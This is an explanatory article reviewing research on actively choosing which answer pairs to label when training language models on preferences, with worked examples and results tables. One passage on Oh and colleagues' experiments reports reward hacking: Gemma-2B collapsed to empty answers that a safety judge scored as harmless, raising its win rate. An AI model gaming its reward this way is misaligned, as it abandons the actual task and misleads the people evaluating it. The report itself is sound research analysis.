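If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the signals for A and B are 0.2 and −0.2 without ε. With an ε of 0.01, they are 0.21 and −0.19, so training raises the probability of good answers slightly more than it lowers that of bad ones. The researchers also tried online training without a reward model, as in DPO. Their best version improved somewhat on offline training but performed much worse than the online method with a reward model.

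The paper's more striking figure is a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. No one has run that experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. For offline training, this means going 5,000 times beyond the largest run. The curve also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, so a lower ceiling for either would change the estimate.

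The simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, without the errors people make when they get tired or misread an answer. It also judged the final test, so the win rate measures how well the model learned to produce answers that this particular annotator prefers. The comparison is fair because all four methods were tested under these conditions, but real annotators could reduce the advantage of selection. On the other hand, the system didn't choose its prompts, and Asghari and colleagues suggest adding prompt selection as a next step.

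### Choosing by single reasoning steps

A process reward model estimates whether each step in an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Asking people to label individual steps is the closest counterpart in language models to asking about single states. It takes a lot of work because someone has to check the reasoning line by line.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, use a shared network with several heads to find solutions worth checking. Their method, ActPRM, reads the steps in order and stops at the first one that the heads on average consider more likely wrong than right. It ignores everything after that step, because correctness is hard to define once the reasoning has gone wrong. It selects the solution if, at any step up to that point,

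larger of μ and 1 − μ < 0.95, or σ > 0.005

where μ is the average probability that the step is correct and σ is the standard deviation across the heads. Suppose the heads agree closely on these two solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes, because of step 3 |
| Solution 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.60 | No |

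Step 4 is equally uncertain in both, but it isn't counted because it comes after the first predicted error. The system measures uncertainty for each step but sends the whole solution for labelling. A checker would usually have to read the earlier steps anyway to judge a later one.

A language model with 32 billion parameters labelled the solutions. On a set of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched training on the full set while using half the labels. With that many labels, it scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random selection on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds using results on the same benchmark, which somewhat inflates ActPRM's score, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

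Using both conditions worked better than using either alone. The first condition is a form of uncertainty sampling, which wastes labels when answers are noisy. It probably wastes fewer in mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong and low confidence mostly reflects a lack of knowledge.

Duan and colleagues then applied ActPRM to more than a million unlabelled solutions and kept about 60% of them for labelling. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, the best result for its size at the time. It beat the previous best model by 0.7 points, and its labelling models generated an estimated one-fifth as much text. The two projects also used different problems and labelling procedures, so the comparison with random selection on the same 100,000 solutions is better evidence that the selection rule works.

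## Does active selection beat random selection in language models?

Two studies from the spring of 2026 reach opposite conclusions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing which pairs of answers to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that 10,000 chosen pairs produced better chatbots than 60,000 random ones. The studies used different selection rules, sources of answers and random baselines, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks.

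### One active rule in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters by online DPO. At each step, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, the system picked pairs of answers, a judge labelled them, and DPO updated the model. The active version used Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which keeps the prompts with the most varied answers and then takes the pairs with the largest gap in the model's implicit reward.

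The prompts concerned harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The judges were three versions of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (deliberately weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety). The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the model's answers after DPO to its answers before. They also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check that the model had not lost other abilities. Each result is an average over three runs.

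Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and prompt set. The table shows five of the 27, with the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points:

| Prompts and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
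| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

A win rate of 49% means that training on the chosen pairs achieved nothing in the judge's eyes.

Gemma-2B is the main exception. Its accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average with random pairs but stayed level with actively chosen ones. The large spread suggests that a single run caused the drop, since two runs with almost no change and one that lost about 28 points would give these figures. In such a collapse, the model learns to exploit the judge. In one run with Beaver as the judge, for example, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing within 500 steps, while its win rate climbed above 70%, presumably because an empty answer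 can't be harmful.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models. However, the last row of the table shows a collapse under active selection and none under random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points six times with random pairs and three times with actively selected pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

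Active selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle against 9. A cycle includes writing the candidate answers and updating the model as well as choosing the pairs. If a cycle covers one training batch of 64 pairs, the extra time is less than three seconds per pair. That is a long delay when an automatic judge supplies the labels, but it adds little to the total time if a person spends a minute on each pair.

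The researchers propose that pretraining has already taught these models most of what they need, so alignment mainly adjusts their style. In their view, the current model's answers are all relevant to that adjustment, and random pairs provide variety without any selection. This resembles Clarke's first condition, under which choosing questions doesn't help if a few labels are enough. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments didn't vary the strength of pretraining independently of other factors. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, two sources of prompts and no model above seven billion parameters.

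### Choosing among thirty models' answers

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answer every prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on a frozen reward model, predicts a reward for each answer and a range around it:

lower bound = r̄ − βσ

upper bound = r̄ + βσ

Here r̄ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ is the standard deviation across its members, and β is 1 or 2. A rule picks one pair of answers per prompt. A language model with 235 billion parameters scores both answers from 1 to 5, and the one with the higher score is labelled as preferred. The ensemble trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

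Suppose four answers to a prompt have these predictions:

| Answer | Average prediction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |

InfoMax considers only uncertainty, so it picks the pair for which the chance of winning is most uncertain. It compares A with B, because A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 21% to 85%.

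Double Thompson sampling makes two random draws from these ranges and compares the top answer from each. It also compares A with B, since no draw can put C or D on top.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that favour pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another, so it pairs A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest gap between the upper bound of one answer and the lower bound of the other. It compares B with D, where the gap could be as large as 2.8 − (−0.7) = 3.5, although A and C are furthest apart in their average predictions.

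The researchers used each finished set of labels in two ways, starting from the same model with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks, and they separately trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far apart the judge scored the two answers in a pair:

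| Rule | Average gap in judge's score | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain on reward benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for fine-tuning or 0.02 on the reward benchmark. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both measures. InfoMax was worse than random for fine-tuning, and its lead of 0.019 on the reward benchmark was just too small to count as significant. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random on both. It found excellent answers, but two excellent answers differ little in quality.

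### How secure the gains are

The fine-tuning gain persisted in further tests. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The same was true on three other sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares chat answers, contributes most to the average. Without it, DRTS still gains +0.083 and DeltaUCB +0.067, compared with +0.036 for random selection.

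The gain on the reward benchmark is less certain. Over the five seeds, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as random selection's +0.278. The higher figures in the table come from settings that the researchers chose from 12 combinations for their scores on the same benchmark. Given DRTS's spread of 0.025 between seeds, the best of 12 equally good settings would score about 0.04 too high by luck. On the other three sets of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.023 to 0.039, while DRTS ranged from 0.012 behind to 0.040 ahead. There may be a small real gain, but these results don't establish it.

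It is also unclear how much of the fine-tuning gain comes from active learning. One baseline always pairs an answer from Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model with one from its 0.6-billion-parameter model, and treats the larger model's answer as better. This requires no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet its fine-tuning gain was +0.137, larger than that of any active rule. On the reward benchmark, its gain was +0.100, far below that of random selection.

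None of the nine methods compared picks the pair with the largest average predicted gap while ignoring uncertainty. Without that control, one can't tell whether the uncertainty estimates helped or whether a decent reward model alone would have been enough. The ensemble also began with an advantage, because the frozen reward model it was built on had already learned from a large collection of preferences.

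### The delta learning hypothesis

The fixed pairing of a large model with a small one comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it can already write.

In a toy experiment, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it favour answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught it to write more headings rather than to write three. With the preference reversed, it wrote an average of 1.1.

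They then applied this to an eight-billion-parameter model, pairing answers from a three-billion-parameter model with answers from one half that size. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on an established dataset instead gave a score of 63.0, and that dataset used much larger models to write the answers and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements to label them.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points towards the truth, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference between them has a component of 0.2 towards the truth, even though both teachers are poor. For a student with a cosine of α, the useful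 part of the push is

(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − α²)

which is 0.07 for a student at 0.8. The teachers' own errors push the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions they rarely line up with the errors the student already has. Training has to stop in time, however, or the student picks up the teachers' errors too.

A gap in quality between the better and worse answers doesn't guarantee an improvement. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model being trained worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the better answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the worse ones. The researchers suspect that training suppressed the worse answers even though they were better than anything that model could write itself.

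The levelling off at a gap of 0.55 is hard to reconcile with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where random pairs already had an average gap of 0.96 and larger gaps still helped substantially. The scores come from different judges, so the scales may not match. Two fixed models may also differ in similar ways across prompts, whereas random pairs from 30 models differ in many unrelated ways, which could make the direction of improvement harder to learn.

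### Why a predictable comparison can still be useful

These findings seem to contradict the basic argument for active learning, because the reward model can usually predict the label when one answer is much better than the other.

The contradiction disappears once we distinguish the ensemble from the model trained on the labels. If the ensemble gives answer A a 99% chance of winning, the label provides it with at most 0.08 bits of information. But DPO trains a different model, whose implicit reward measures how much it has changed since training began. At the start, the implicit reward gap is therefore zero for every pair, and the predicted probability is 50%. The slope of the loss is 0.5, so the pair has a large effect on the model however obvious the answer was to the ensemble. The new reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' evaluation also started without the ensemble's knowledge, which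 may be why obvious pairs did not harm it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, turned this distinction into a score for pairs that already have labels:

score = |gap according to an outside reward model| − |gap in the model's implicit reward|

A pair with an outside gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 0.2 scores 2.8, because the model has not yet learned a clear difference. If both gaps are 3, the score is 0. Training on the top 40% of a dataset by this score worked better than selecting data by either gap alone or training on a random 40%.

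By this score, the rule that Oh and colleagues tested seems to select the wrong pairs, since it picks those with the largest implicit gaps. Muldrew and colleagues hoped that selecting such pairs would catch confident mistakes, but an example from Huang and colleagues counts against relying on this. The outside reward model rated one answer 6.2 points higher, the language model rated the other 5.5 points higher, and the language model was right. Huang and colleagues' score for this pair is only 0.7, so the pair would not be a priority for training.

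Papers describe Muldrew and colleagues' rule inconsistently. *CoAct* (2026) uses a baseline version that selects the pairs on which the model is least certain, the opposite of what Oh and colleagues tested. Results reported under the same name may therefore come from opposite rules.

Another study supports using pairs with clear differences for DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split a dataset into three groups by the difference between the two answers' scores and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger differences produced better models. When the two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one it is supposed to encourage. Those pairs were still useful for training the model simply to imitate the better answer.

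*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that small reward gaps worked poorly, but that taking the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the average reward worked better than taking the lowest-scoring answer, which gives the widest gap.

All this is a reason to train on pairs with a large gap, but not necessarily to pay someone to label them. If a reward model predicts a label with 99% confidence, a developer can use that prediction for free, as Ji and colleagues did with confident predictions in ADPO, and save human labels for the uncertain pairs. Asghari and colleagues make the two decisions separately. They ask about the most uncertain pair, and also train the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

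### Why the two studies disagree

**The selection rule** is the best-supported explanation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* varied the rule while keeping the answers, the judge and the training procedure the same, and the gain from fine-tuning ranged from +0.016 to +0.127. Changing the rule alone turned a loss against random selection into a clear win. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and there are good reasons to think it was a poor one for DPO.

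The source of the answers probably matters too. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones. When the judge scored all 30 answers to each prompt, the best and worst were 3.32 points apart on average. Answers from a single model are likely to be closer in quality, which leaves smaller gaps for DRTS or DeltaUCB to exploit. But InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection even with this varied pool. Asghari and colleagues gained from active selection among 16 answers from one model, so a pool drawn from many models isn't essential.

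**What the labels train** affects how much selection helps, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself, because both studies used DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. DRTS's lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, which is no more than SimPO's usual variation between seeds. Random pairs with SimPO gained 0.166, more than any selection rule achieved with DPO, although most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. Careful selection may therefore help partly by making up for a weakness of DPO. The ranking also changes when the labels train a reward model. InfoMax was about level with random selection there, but clearly behind it in fine-tuning.

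The random baseline was stronger in Oh and colleagues' experiments than in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their random pairs came from the model in training, so the labels always concerned its current behaviour. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, other models wrote the answers, and DPO began only after all the labels had been collected. Asghari and colleagues found that continual updating improves results a great deal even with random pairs, so an online baseline already includes much of the available gain, though selection still added to it in their experiments. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from selection in 2022 even though their random baseline was offline, so a strong baseline isn't the only reason active selection can fail.

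The two studies differ in both the selection rule and the source of the answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in results. Running DRTS on the current model's own answers, within Oh and colleagues' set-up, would help separate the two effects. If DRTS beat random selection there, the selection rule would have been the main problem.

### What developers have used

The published recipes that Melikidze and colleagues describe mostly use fixed rules to choose training pairs. The open models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on datasets in which several models answer each prompt, a judge scores the answers, and the same procedure picks a pair regardless of the reward model's uncertainty. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, used delta learning, which chooses pairs deliberately but isn't active learning, because the pairing never changes in response to the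 labels.

The closest link to a large commercial developer is Asghari and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind. They took their prompts from an internal collection that the company routinely uses to train its models after pretraining. But the annotators were simulated and the paper describes a research experiment, so it isn't evidence that Google chooses its human comparisons this way.
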